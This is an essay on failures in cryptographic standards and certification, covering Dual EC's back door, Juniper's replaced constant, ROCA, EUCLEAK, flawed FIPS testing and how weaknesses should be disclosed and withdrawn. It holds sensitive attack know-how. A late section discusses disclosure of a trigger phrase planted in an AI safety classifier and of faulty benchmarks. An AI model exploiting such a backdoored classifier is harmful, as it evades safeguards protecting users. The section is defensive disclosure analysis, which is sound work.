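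OpenSSL's developers found the standard unclear and asked their accredited laboratory whether they could choose the points. The laboratory said they could not, according to a notice by Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validation. Marquess already knew of Dual EC's dubious reputation, but he included it because a sponsor was paying for everything in SP 800-90, and because validations were so slow and expensive that it made sense to put as much as possible into each one.

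No vendor had to include Dual EC. DavidJohnston (2014) points out in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*, a reader's comment on a news site, that any of the standard's four generators would satisfy FIPS 140. The rule affected only vendors who offered Dual EC.

Known-answer tests partly explain why such a rule seems natural. On the 19-point curve used earlier, a generator in state 7 outputs 0, 16 and 9. If an implementer replaces Q with 2Q, the same starting state gives 9, 0 and 7, and a laboratory checking for the first list will fail the product. NIST could have avoided this by having vendors declare their points and computing the expected answers from them, but its testing instructions provided only for the official points.

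### A generator that passed hundreds of tests and never worked

The Dual EC code in OpenSSL's validated module could not produce random numbers in normal use. Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University found this in 2013. By then, the code had passed the official algorithm tests several hundred times, in the original validation and in later ones on other platforms.

The fault was in the continuous test. At the first request there is no previous block to compare with, so the code generates one and stores it for comparison, then generates a second block for the user. Between the two, it should move the generator to its next state. For Dual EC it didn't do this when the software supplied additional input, which OpenSSL did automatically. The second block therefore repeated the first, and the continuous test detected the repetition and stopped the generator as if it were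 stuck. Adding one line of code would have fixed the fault.

The tests the laboratories used could not have revealed the fault. Normal operation discards the first block, so its output doesn't match the official answers. OpenSSL therefore provided a separate test mode that keeps the first block, and Dual EC worked correctly in that mode, with or without additional input. Marquess wrote that FIPS 140-2 testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems".

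In this case the fault did no harm, since it kept people from using a generator with a back door. Marquess took it as proof that nobody had used OpenSSL's Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues are slightly more cautious, because a user could have repaired the code privately. OpenSSL decided not to repair it, because NIST had by then advised against Dual EC and changing even one line would have required formal retesting. The project began removing Dual EC from the module instead.

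An earlier fault in the same product was dangerous. In 2007, OpenSSL announced that version 1.1.1 of its validated module never gave its generator a proper random start. A mistake in the self-test code left the generator with the key and seed from its last self-test, so only the date and time made its output vary. Ordinary OpenSSL, without the validated module, did not have this fault. Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, was not surprised, because developers have to add code that makes the generator predictable in order to pass the tests, and the tests then examine only that version. Linux Today's *when worlds collide* reported that approval of a repair could take four to six months.

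### ROCA and EUCLEAK

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports, computers and login tokens. Researchers have found two serious flaws in the cryptographic software it supplies with these chips, both in products certified at high levels.

| | ROCA (2017) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The software chose RSA primes from a small, structured set | The time taken by one calculation revealed a secret number |
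| Undetected for | At least 5 years | About 14 years |
| Evaluations passed | Total unknown; researchers matched 16 certified smart cards to the flaw | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations |
| Attacker needs | The public key and enough computing time | A few minutes with the opened device, and equipment costing about €10,000 |
| Consequence | Attackers could compute private keys, and Estonia had to replace the certificates on its identity cards | Attackers could clone a login token |

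An RSA key is the product N of two secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them from N. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that every prime from Infineon's library had the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more. For a 512-bit key, this left about 2⁹⁹ possible primes, when a random 256-bit number can take 2²⁵⁶ values. Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, later invented a method for factoring N when half the bits of one prime are known, and the structure gives an attacker enough information to use it. A 2,048-bit key takes at most about 100 years on one processor core, or five weeks on a thousand.

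The structure also makes every key recognizable. Suppose M is only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65,537 by 210 leaves remainder 17, so each prime's remainder must be a power of 17. There are only 12 possible values: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. The primes 227 and 293 leave 17 and 83, and their product, 66,511, leaves 151, which is also on the list. An ordinary key's remainder could take any of 48 values, so it would be on the list about a quarter of the time. The chance that ten ordinary keys would all be on the list is about one in a million. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance of a false match on a single key is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴.

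Without access to the library's code, Nemec and colleagues generated many keys on the chips and noticed that the remainders were unevenly distributed. A laboratory could have done the same, but a conformity test gave it no reason to, because every key was the product of two primes and worked correctly. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library only as compiled files, without the source code, even for certification. RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) argues that the certificate covered the secure implementation of a function, not the security of the function itself. Infineon's shortcut for making primes was itself unsound, and on this account evaluators never judged it.

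At least tens of millions of devices used the flawed library. In June 2017, an Austrian health provider sent EU governments a warning memo naming two affected products. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues followed the references in those products' certificates to two Infineon chips, and from there to more than a hundred other certificates. Estonia's identity card was not among them because it used the same library on a different chip. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the card. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November. According to *ROCA* (2017), state officials had found no sign of identity theft.

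EUCLEAK concerns ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature the device picks a secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where d is the long-term private key, h is computed from the message, r is a public value derived from k, and N is the number of points in use on the curve. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for d. Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose number and duration depend on k. Inverting 4 modulo 17, for example, takes two divisions, but inverting 11 takes four. The library first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too short.

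Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, measured these times with a small electromagnetic probe held over the chip and cloned a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. Computing the key from the recordings took about a day. A thief must also open the case and, for many accounts, know the password, so Roche still considers using an affected token safer than using none. Users cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, and most other affected chips will stay vulnerable until replaced. Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024, and Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, confirms that tokens with firmware 5.7 or later are safe. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip running the company's own library had the flaw, but did not test passports or cars.

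According to Roche, the evaluators had the source code this time, but about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5 still did not prevent the flaw. Roche's project took two years, with long breaks, and nearly failed. An evaluation with a fixed budget may stop well before that point.

High-level certification may still have some value. Janovsky and colleagues matched more than 5,000 certificates with the US government's vulnerability database. Products at higher assurance levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as the others, but these were less severe on average, with a moderate correlation of −0.28 between assurance level and severity. This doesn't prove that evaluation made the products safer, because vendors who pay for a high level may also be more careful. The comparison leaves out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database. Among products other than smart cards,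 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The rest were already public by then, although some of those products may have contained a fix that the matching could not detect.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that a component fails on a fraction f of its inputs, and a tester tries n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If an implementation fails on 0.1% of tests, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is about 5%. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 30,000 tests without a failure would lower it to about 0.01%.

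This is useful against accidental faults that show up fairly often. It is nearly useless against a fault that appears on one input in 2⁶⁴, such as a planted line of code that reveals the key when a message begins with eight particular bytes. The chance that 3,000 tests meet it is

3,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A tester using random inputs would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ of them to have a 95% chance of triggering a planted line of code, which would take about 1,750 years at a billion tests a second. Whoever planted the line can trigger it on the first attempt, so a low failure rate on random inputs offers no protection against somebody who chooses the input.

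The calculation also assumes that the component behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenSSL's Dual EC passed all its tests but failed on every real request, so more tests in the same mode would not have helped. A laboratory could close this gap fairly cheaply by also testing the product in the mode that customers will run.

By the same formula, if each of the 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips had independently had a 5% chance of finding the timing flaw, the probability of all 80 missing it would have been only 1.7%. Either the chance per evaluation was lower, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is very plausible, since many were repeat evaluations of the same chip families, and the evaluators may have used similar methods and relied on earlier results.

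### Checks that can find what random tests miss

A reviewer with access to the source code can find a trigger without guessing it. A line that compares a message with a fixed 64-bit number looks suspicious to anyone who reads it. But reviewers still have to read the right lines and understand them. Debian's random-number fault and EUCLEAK both survived for years in code that outsiders or evaluators could inspect.

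Testers can compare two versions of a component that separate teams wrote independently from the same specification. Any difference in output reveals a mistake in at least one version. Comparing them on random inputs can miss rare triggers, just as random testing can, but an operator who runs both versions in daily use checks every real input, including the one an attacker sends. Separate implementations also limit the damage from a flaw. Roche notes that the largest smart-card manufacturers usually write their own libraries, even for Infineon's chips, so a flaw in Infineon's library doesn't reach their cards. However, comparison won't reveal a bad constant in the specification if both teams copy it.

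A mathematical proof that the code computes the specified function covers all 2⁶⁴ inputs. Firefox and Chrome both contain elliptic-curve code verified this way with proof-checking software. At its highest levels, Common Criteria requires formal verification of the specification but, as Janovsky and colleagues point out, not of the implementation. But a proof covers only the stated property. A proof that Infineon's library always returned two primes would not have ruled out ROCA. That would have required a further statement about how many different primes the library could return, and ruling out EUCLEAK would have required one about timing.

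All these checks apply to a particular piece of source code, but the customer receives a compiled program. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source with the stated tools gets the same file, bit for bit, and can compare it with the one in the product. This addresses a common problem in evaluations. Patel describes vendors who could give a version number but could not connect it to the firmware they had sent to the laboratory, and certificates that predated a patch in the product on sale. Reproducible builds help less with security chips. Infineon's library sits in protected memory that users cannot read, so the laboratory or the manufacturer would have to make the comparison for them.

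## Reporting a suspected weakness

Anyone who finds a weakness has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when to make it public. Between them, the people who noticed the danger in Dual EC told a patent office, a closed committee, NIST and finally an audience of cryptographers. NIST kept the generator in its standard for more than six years after the last of these warnings.

### The Dual EC warnings

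In January 2005 Certicom filed a provisional patent application naming its cryptographers Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone as inventors. As Bernstein and colleagues describe it, the company wanted rights both to using the back door in Dual EC, for example to give police access to messages, and to avoiding it by deriving the constants from seeds. The inventors also pointed out that TLS sends random values unencrypted, and later attacks started from those values. Certicom's US patent covers only the avoidance methods, which gave the company a possible claim against anyone who made Dual EC safe.

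The US patent office shows defence agencies applications that might affect national security, and the agencies can ask it to keep them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in March or April 2005, and in February 2006 the department recommended against secrecy. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, which is part of the department, knew of the back door by April 2005. But the department had to judge only whether publication would harm national security, so nobody reviewing the application had a reason to ask whether the standard was safe.

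Brown wrote years later that he had tried to publicize the problem, "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a paper he posted in March 2006. He had expected publicity to make NIST and the ANSI group withdraw the constants. A patent application was a poor way to achieve this, because it normally stays confidential for 18 months and is not sent to anyone who can change a draft standard.

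Ferguson reported the attack to the right people, the ANSI group, in 2005. The NSA, which had supplied the constants, replied with the assurances described earlier. Bernstein and colleagues point out that NIST could have recommended a new Q made from a seed and still allowed the NSA's Q as an option, which would have met the NSA's stated need. Instead, NIST kept recommending the NSA's Q. Nobody told the public about Ferguson's report, so outsiders who read NIST's draft that December did not know anyone had raised the possibility of a back door.

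Gjøsteen sent NIST his paper on the bias in March 2006. In his 2004 presentation, Johnson had acknowledged some bias, but Gjøsteen showed that it was worse than Johnson had said. He conceded that the practical effect was modest, but argued that a generator based on number theory should not have such flaws. In May, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko improved his attack and called Dual EC insecure. The obvious remedy, releasing far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door, but Schoenmakers and Sidorenko saw no reason to use the generator even with that change.

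Both papers came after NIST's deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments, so lateness doesn't explain why it left the bias in. NIST may have thought the bias too small to matter, but it kept the design unchanged even though the papers had demonstrated an actual defect.

Certicom's application became public on 27 July 2006, about a month after NIST published the standard. It contained a full explanation of the back door that anyone could read online, but few people noticed it until December 2013, when a Twitter user mentioned it and Lange presented it at a conference.

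Shumow and Ferguson gave the first warning that people noticed, in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. Elaine Barker, one of the standard's two listed authors, replied to him in a letter for NIST. She wrote that NIST had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and that "for this reason" it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

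By the end of 2007, academic cryptographers considered Dual EC discredited. Yet in 2013, NIST's list of validated products still included dozens of commercial libraries that implemented it. Its official status had not changed, and companies that chose components by their certificates had no particular reason to follow conference talks.

### The burden of proof

NIST's reply put the burden of proof on the critics, who could not have met it. Some number d linking P and Q always exists, so the only question is whether anyone knows it. Proving that the NSA did would have taken a confession or a leak.

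If the NSA had made Q from a seed, it could easily have answered the suspicion by publishing the seed. If it had made Q from a private key and then destroyed the key, it could not have proved that the key was gone, but it could have agreed to a new Q.

Replacing Q would have caused most users little trouble. Two computers must use the same cipher to read each other's messages, but each runs its own random-number generator, so a product with the new Q could still communicate with one that used the old Q. Removing Dual EC altogether would have left three other generators in the standard.

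A simple rule is to remove a component when

qL > C,

where q is the chance that someone holds the secret, L is the harm they could do and C is the cost of removal. With invented figures, a 5% chance of $1 billion in harm justifies spending up to $50 million. NIST's answer in effect treated q as zero because nobody had proved that it was one. In 2005, when Ferguson made his report, C was also much smaller, since NIST had not yet published the standard and could still change the draft.

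If a conceivable back door were enough to remove a component, anyone could get a good one withdrawn by casting suspicion on it. Suspicion about the seed of P-256, for example, could have forced everyone to replace a curve that still looks sound. This would have been very expensive, because both ends of a connection have to use the same curve.

Nobody had identified a class of weak curves that might include P-256, whereas Shumow and Ferguson had described an attack on Dual_EC_DRBG that was complete except for one number. Once such an attack has been described, the supplier should have to show where the constants came from. If it can't, the standards body should replace them or remove the component, without waiting for evidence of intent.

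### Private drafts and the review group

Software developers commonly handle faults by coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the people who can repair the fault, and they agree on a date for telling everyone else. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software. Coin Insider reports that the developers checked the bug and released patches before announcing it.

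Cryptographers can do much the same with attacks on designs. In 2022 MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, published improved attacks on several lattice schemes after consulting NIST for some months. It calculated that the attacks brought Kyber and Dilithium, which later became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, below NIST's required security level. MATZOV released its full report publicly, so outsiders could check this claim.

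HAWK's designers could withdraw the scheme so soon after publication because Anthropic had warned them early, qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

The company followed a similar plan with its lattice papers in November, sharing drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. This time, according to NPR, word of a new result leaked to other researchers after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. By the next day there were rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken RSA, but the papers contained no such method.

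On 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday and that many readers took it as a hint of a big discovery. Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant to announce anything.

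The group's 21 members, who include Boneh of Stanford, Green, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan, serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and prepare to replace an algorithm. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) notes that when the group launched, it had not explained how it would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

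The group published its assessment on the same day as Anthropic's papers, so readers immediately had an expert opinion from outside the company. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) reports that the group also urged AI companies to share such results promptly and standards bodies to approve more varied public-key methods. But several members had seen the drafts beforehand, and a few work for blockchain companies or investors, whose holdings can lose value on rumours of a break. This doesn't show that their assessment was biased, but the group does need written rules on conflicts of interest before it handles a more damaging finding.

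The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) quotes one of the outside readers, Nadim Kobeissi, who asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". He had felt obliged to reassure people himself that the work did not affect the main cryptocurrencies. His complaint seems fair, because once the rumours had spread, Anthropic could have said that its results threatened no system in use without revealing anything about the method.

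### The notices of 2 December

Two days after the papers came out, the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "Frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "super intelligence") had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computers, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) quotes the notice at length.

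On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They wrote that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. Neither notice named a company, an algorithm or a discovery. A US official says in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, that the warning was about a different discovery from the one Anthropic published.

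Reuters could not reconcile the notices, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). They don't strictly contradict each other, since a weakness that doesn't threaten everyone at once could still be significant for a network that must keep its secrets for decades. But a bank or hospital could not tell from the notices how urgently it had to act.

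The accompanying guidance was more specific about what to do. The NSA asked operators to list where they use encryption, move to TLS 1.3, replace certificates and decide how to treat equipment they can't upgrade. Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* reports that the agency also asked them to remove many unapproved algorithms, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had weakened these. The NSA accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which might suggest that it doesn't expect large RSA keys to fail soon, but it didn't say so.

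That night several large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare, urged organisations to make the change as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed on something urgent but that "we can't give you all the details yet". Shostack (2026) records in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack found those guidelines unclear and referred readers to four outside experts for an interpretation.

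### Whether to withhold the details

The case for withholding an attack is strongest when it works on a widely used algorithm. Users can't replace the algorithm quickly, and anyone who learns the method can attack them in the meantime. US agencies, for instance, have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2035 for the remaining systems, according to MeriTalk. Even naming the algorithm could help attackers decide where to spend money on computing. Private review also gives experts time to find mistakes before a claim alarms the public.

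Open publication, however, lets far more people look for those mistakes. In 2024 a researcher named Chen posted what appeared to be a quantum attack on lattice problems, and reviewers soon found a fatal error in its ninth step (Schneier, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. Three other researchers then published a theorem against his approach, and Simon responded in October with a note and a revised draft (*Quantum Security & PQC*, 2026). People who have not been briefed on the discoveries behind the December notices cannot test them in this way.

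Secrecy also leaves relying parties unable to decide what to replace first, and it does not protect them from someone who already knows the attack or finds it independently. The people who receive a private report may prefer to leave the weakness unrepaired. An intelligence agency, for example, can use it against foreign governments. The Department of Defense knew about the Dual EC attack early, but that did not lead to a public warning.

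There is little reason to keep quiet about a back door like the one in Dual EC. Only the holder of d can use it, and that person already knows about it, so a public warning mainly helps the users. The warning does show other attackers that they could substitute their own Q in a product, as somebody did with Juniper's equipment, but they would still need a way to change the product's code.

The December notices withheld the affected algorithms and key sizes as well as the attack methods. Officials could have named the algorithms and key sizes, roughly estimated the resources an attack would require, and kept only the methods secret until a fixed date. If even naming the algorithms would reveal too much, independent cryptographers could examine the evidence and report how urgent the problem is.

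### A reporting procedure

NIST's open channel for comments, which Bernstein (2020), in *NTRU Prime round3 official comment*, used for a post-quantum candidate, already leaves a dated public record. A full procedure would also need a way to handle sensitive reports and a duty to answer them. It could work as follows:

1. The reporter names the component and version, states the exact claim and supplies a demonstration. If only the holder of a secret could run the real attack, substitute constants will do. The reporter also estimates the attack's cost and declares any patents or other interests.
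2. The report goes to a named person at the approving body, to the designer and to at least two analysts chosen by neither. An intelligence agency may receive a copy but should never be the only recipient.
3. The approving body confirms the date of receipt and sets a publication date at once. It may postpone that date only by publishing a reason.
4. The approving body answers in writing within 30 days. The supplier must explain any disputed constant, but somebody other than the supplier or the standard's authors decides whether the explanation is adequate.
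5. On the publication date, the body releases the report and all the answers. It gives reports that arrive after a comment deadline the same treatment.

The publication date should depend on who could exploit the weakness:

| Weakness | Who could use it once published | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Possible back door that needs a secret number | The holder of the number | Immediately |
| Flaw in a candidate that nobody uses yet | Nobody, since there is nothing to attack | After a few weeks of checking |
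| Software fault that an update can repair | Anyone, until users install the update | With the update, or after 90 days at the latest |
| Practical attack on an algorithm in wide use | Anyone with enough computing power | The algorithm and urgency immediately, the method on a fixed later date |

Under these rules, Ferguson's report would have become public in 2005, before NIST's comment period ended. Gjøsteen could have read it before examining the generator, and NIST would have had to explain in writing why it accepted the NSA's assurance.

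### Reporting flaws in AI components

The private warnings of late 2026 have led to calls for a more formal system. Hours before Anthropic released its papers, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with AI companies and federal agencies. MeriTalk quotes Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure as saying the request shows the need for a government-wide process to evaluate, disclose and respond to cryptographic weaknesses found with AI. Such a process would not cover flaws in the AI components themselves.

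The same procedure could cover benchmarks, graders and safety classifiers, with some changes. Many of these have no approving body, so a report would have to go to the component's maintainers and to the developers known to use it. One faulty classifier may screen several companies' models, so telling only one company would leave the others exposed. Because a model may answer the same request differently each time, the reporter should give the exact input, model version, settings and how many attempts succeeded.

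The timing of disclosure also differs between cryptographic and AI components. If someone has planted a trigger phrase in a safety classifier, anybody who reads the phrase can use it, whereas reading about Dual EC doesn't reveal the secret number d needed to exploit it. The finder should therefore keep the phrase private for a short, fixed period while developers replace the classifier, but tell relying parties immediately that the classifier is unsafe. Publishing corrected answers to a faulty benchmark may put them into later models' training data. The benchmark's maintainers can first announce how many tasks are wrong and how much the errors change the published scores, then release the tasks once they have written replacements.

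## Withdrawing a component and removing it from use

NIST could end its approval of Dual EC by publishing a few documents. Getting the generator out of products took longer, because that work fell to companies NIST didn't control. A complete withdrawal and recall has seven steps:

1. The approving body advises everyone to stop using the component.
2. It reopens the standard for public comment, so that outsiders can point out related faults.
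3. It removes the component from the text.
4. The testing programme stops validating products that depend on the component.
5. Somebody draws up an inventory of the affected products.
6. Manufacturers release replacements, and users install them.
7. Somebody other than the manufacturer confirms that the component is gone.

### Dual EC from September 2013 to June 2015

Kostyuk and Landau write that within days of the *New York Times* article, NIST advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. The later steps were slower, and some have no date.

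| Step | What happened | Time after September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim advice | NIST told everyone to stop using Dual EC | Days |
| Reopened comment | NIST held two rounds, the second ending around January 2015 | Days, then 16 months |
| Removal from the text | NIST dropped Dual EC from the draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015 | 7 months, then 21 months |
| End of validation | No separate date in NIST's timetable | Unclear |
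| Inventory | No entry in NIST's timetable | Missing |
| Replacement | RSA changed its default in November 2013 and removed the code between March 2015 and April 2016 | 2 months, then 18 to 31 months |
| Confirmation | No entry in NIST's timetable | Missing |

The timetable comes from Kelsey's talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. It covers NIST's advice, comment rounds and reviews, but not the search for affected products. NIST's validation lists showed which libraries implemented Dual EC. To find the affected products, NIST would have had to ask the makers of those libraries who their buyers were, and then ask the buyers whether the generator was switched on.

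NIST's notices did not change the ISO and ANSI standards, which also contained Dual EC. ISO and ANSI each had to amend their own text through their own committees, whose work is much harder for outsiders to follow than NIST's. A manufacturer that claimed conformity with the ISO text could have concluded that NIST's advice did not apply to it.

Without a step to confirm removal, related code could stay in use unnoticed. In December 2017, engineers found that some Canon printers containing RSA's BSAFE library were still using Extended Random, a TLS extension that reduces the computation needed to exploit Dual EC's back door. Nobody had been searching for these printers. Engineers noticed them when connections failed because Extended Random used the same identifying number as part of the new TLS 1.3.

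### Why products still contained it in 2013

Academic cryptographers had dismissed Dual EC by the end of 2007, but the validated libraries described earlier still offered it six years later. Most of them used it only if a developer selected it. In BSAFE, however, it was the default generator from 2004 until 2013, so developers who kept the default settings got Dual EC, perhaps without having heard of it.

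According to Reuters, RSA's business managers, not its technical staff, handled the reported $10 million deal with the NSA. RSA denied that it knew in 2004 of a back door or knowingly put one in its products. This may well be true, since the default predates the first known warnings and the managers could have seen a request from a government customer as ordinary business. But RSA has largely declined to explain why it kept the default after 2007, when its cryptographers could hardly have missed the criticism.

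NIST also had no regular way to reconsider a standard already in force. Kelsey acknowledged that anyone who found an attack outside a comment period had no clear address to report it to. A critic could write to the authors, but they had already decided to keep the generator. Kelsey said NIST planned to keep an address open for every document.

### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, received NIST's advice in 2013 and concluded that its products were safe, although by then they had been shipping for about a year with a constant inserted by an intruder.

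The products were NetScreen devices, which run an operating system called ScreenOS and connect offices through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link across the public internet. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the short version of a 2016 paper by Checkoway, Maskiewicz and eight colleagues, reconstructs the case from dozens of ScreenOS releases. Juniper added Dual EC in version 6.2, in October 2008, using its own point Q instead of NIST's. According to a Bloomberg report that Kostyuk and Landau cite, it apparently did so at the Department of Defense's request.

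As a sensible precaution, Juniper's design was supposed to use Dual EC only to supply starting values for an older generator, X9.31, and to pass only X9.31's output to the rest of the software. An attacker would then never have had the raw Dual EC output needed for the attack.

A programming error kept X9.31 from running, so the software used raw Dual EC output instead. X9.31 was supposed to produce eight bytes at a time in a loop that ran four times and stopped once a counter passed 31. Before the loop began, another part of the program fetched new starting values from Dual EC, using the same counter and leaving it at 32, so the loop stopped before its first pass. That part also left 32 bytes of Dual EC output where the software expected to find the finished random numbers.

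Other changes in the same release made the output easier to exploit:

| | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting values for X9.31 | Every 10,000 requests, from physical randomness | Every request, from Dual EC | The faulty code ran every time |
| Loop counter | Separate | Shared | X9.31 never ran |
| Random value sent unencrypted | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | An eavesdropper saw 30 bytes of one block, and the attack needs about 26 |
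| Random values prepared in advance | No | Yes, usually before the secret keys | One recorded connection was often enough |

Anyone who knew the secret number d for Juniper's Q could have decrypted VPN traffic from 2008 onwards. Juniper has never explained how it generated Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew d.

In 2012 somebody gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the point Q. The small edit changed the point's x-coordinate and updated the expected result of the known-answer test so that the device's self-test would still pass. Official releases contained the new Q from August 2012. By April 2013 somebody had also inserted a password that gave full control of the device, apparently in a separate operation.

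In October 2013 Juniper responded to the news about Dual EC by telling customers in an article that ScreenOS "should not be vulnerable" because the company had generated its own points and X9.31 processed the output. By then the intruder had replaced Q, and X9.31 had not processed the output for five years. Juniper would have discovered the intrusion that month if it had compared Q in the current release with Q in the 2008 release.

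Juniper announced the discovery on 17 December 2015 and attributed it to an internal code review. It has refused to give further details, even after a congressional hearing. Outsiders testing the devices could not have found the change, because the output looks equally random with either Q. The accredited laboratory could have found the earlier error, because ScreenOS was certified for the X9.31 generator but never ran it.

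Intruders who held the matching d could have read this traffic for more than three years, including 27 months after NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. Juniper's first repair restored the original Q but left Dual EC in place. Researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection, each from a single recording. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC after the press covered these results.

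Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Kostyuk and Landau accept this and call the result the worst possible outcome, an American back door in the hands of a rival state. The code doesn't identify the intruder, so the attribution depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

### SHA-0 and SHA-1

Two older withdrawals, both of hash functions designed by the NSA, were handled very differently. These functions turn a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint, and a digital signature normally covers the fingerprint, not the file itself. Someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get a harmless contract signed and attach the signature to a harmful one. Finding a collision by trying files until two match takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

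NIST published the first function, now called SHA-0, in 1993. The NSA soon withdrew it, and in 1995 NIST issued SHA-1 as its replacement. Both stretch each block of the message into 80 words before mixing it. SHA-0 computes every word after the sixteenth from four earlier ones:

W(t) = W(t−3) ⊕ W(t−8) ⊕ W(t−14) ⊕ W(t−16),

where ⊕ compares two words bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. SHA-1 then also moves every bit of the result one place to the left, with the first bit going to the end. In SHA-0, bit 5 of a new word depends only on bit 5 of earlier words, so an attacker can follow each position separately. The shift mixes the positions.

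The NSA said that the change corrected a flaw, but didn't describe the flaw. Users knew they should switch, but not how urgently or whether other designs had the same problem. Anyone could compare the two texts and see which line had changed, which may have told attackers more than the agency wished. In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that finds SHA-0 collisions in about 2⁶¹ steps, and in 2004 Joux and others produced a collision. These results showed that the NSA had been right, but in 1995 nobody outside the agency could have distinguished an honest repair from a change that introduced a weakness.

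The hash function SHA-1 has been withdrawn publicly and in stages. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues published a way to find two files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in about 2⁶⁹ steps, some 2,000 times fewer than trying files at random until two matched. That was still too many steps to carry out at the time. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010, and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Major browsers stopped accepting it on websites early in 2017. That February, researchers from Google and a Dutch institute published two different PDF files with the same fingerprint, which they had found after about 2⁶³ computations. In 2022 NIST set a deadline of 31 December 2030 for ending the remaining uses.

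Publication of the first attack gave users an estimate of the danger that they could check, twelve years before the first collision. Attackers learned the method too, but for most of that time it took too much computation to use. Many organisations did nothing until browsers forced them to act, so they wasted part of the time they had been given.

Withdrawing SHA-0 without disclosing its flaw worked because the standard was two years old, had few users and had a replacement that differed by one operation. Withdrawing SHA-1 the same way in 2005 would have meant asking users across the internet to make an expensive change without telling them why.

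### What makes a recall possible

A recall starts with an inventory, because owners can't replace a component they don't know they have. Experts at a May 2026 panel said many US agencies couldn't confidently identify the cryptography protecting their systems, according to FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). One remedy is a cryptographic bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every algorithm and library in a product. If RSA's customers had received such lists, they could have quickly searched them for Dual EC.

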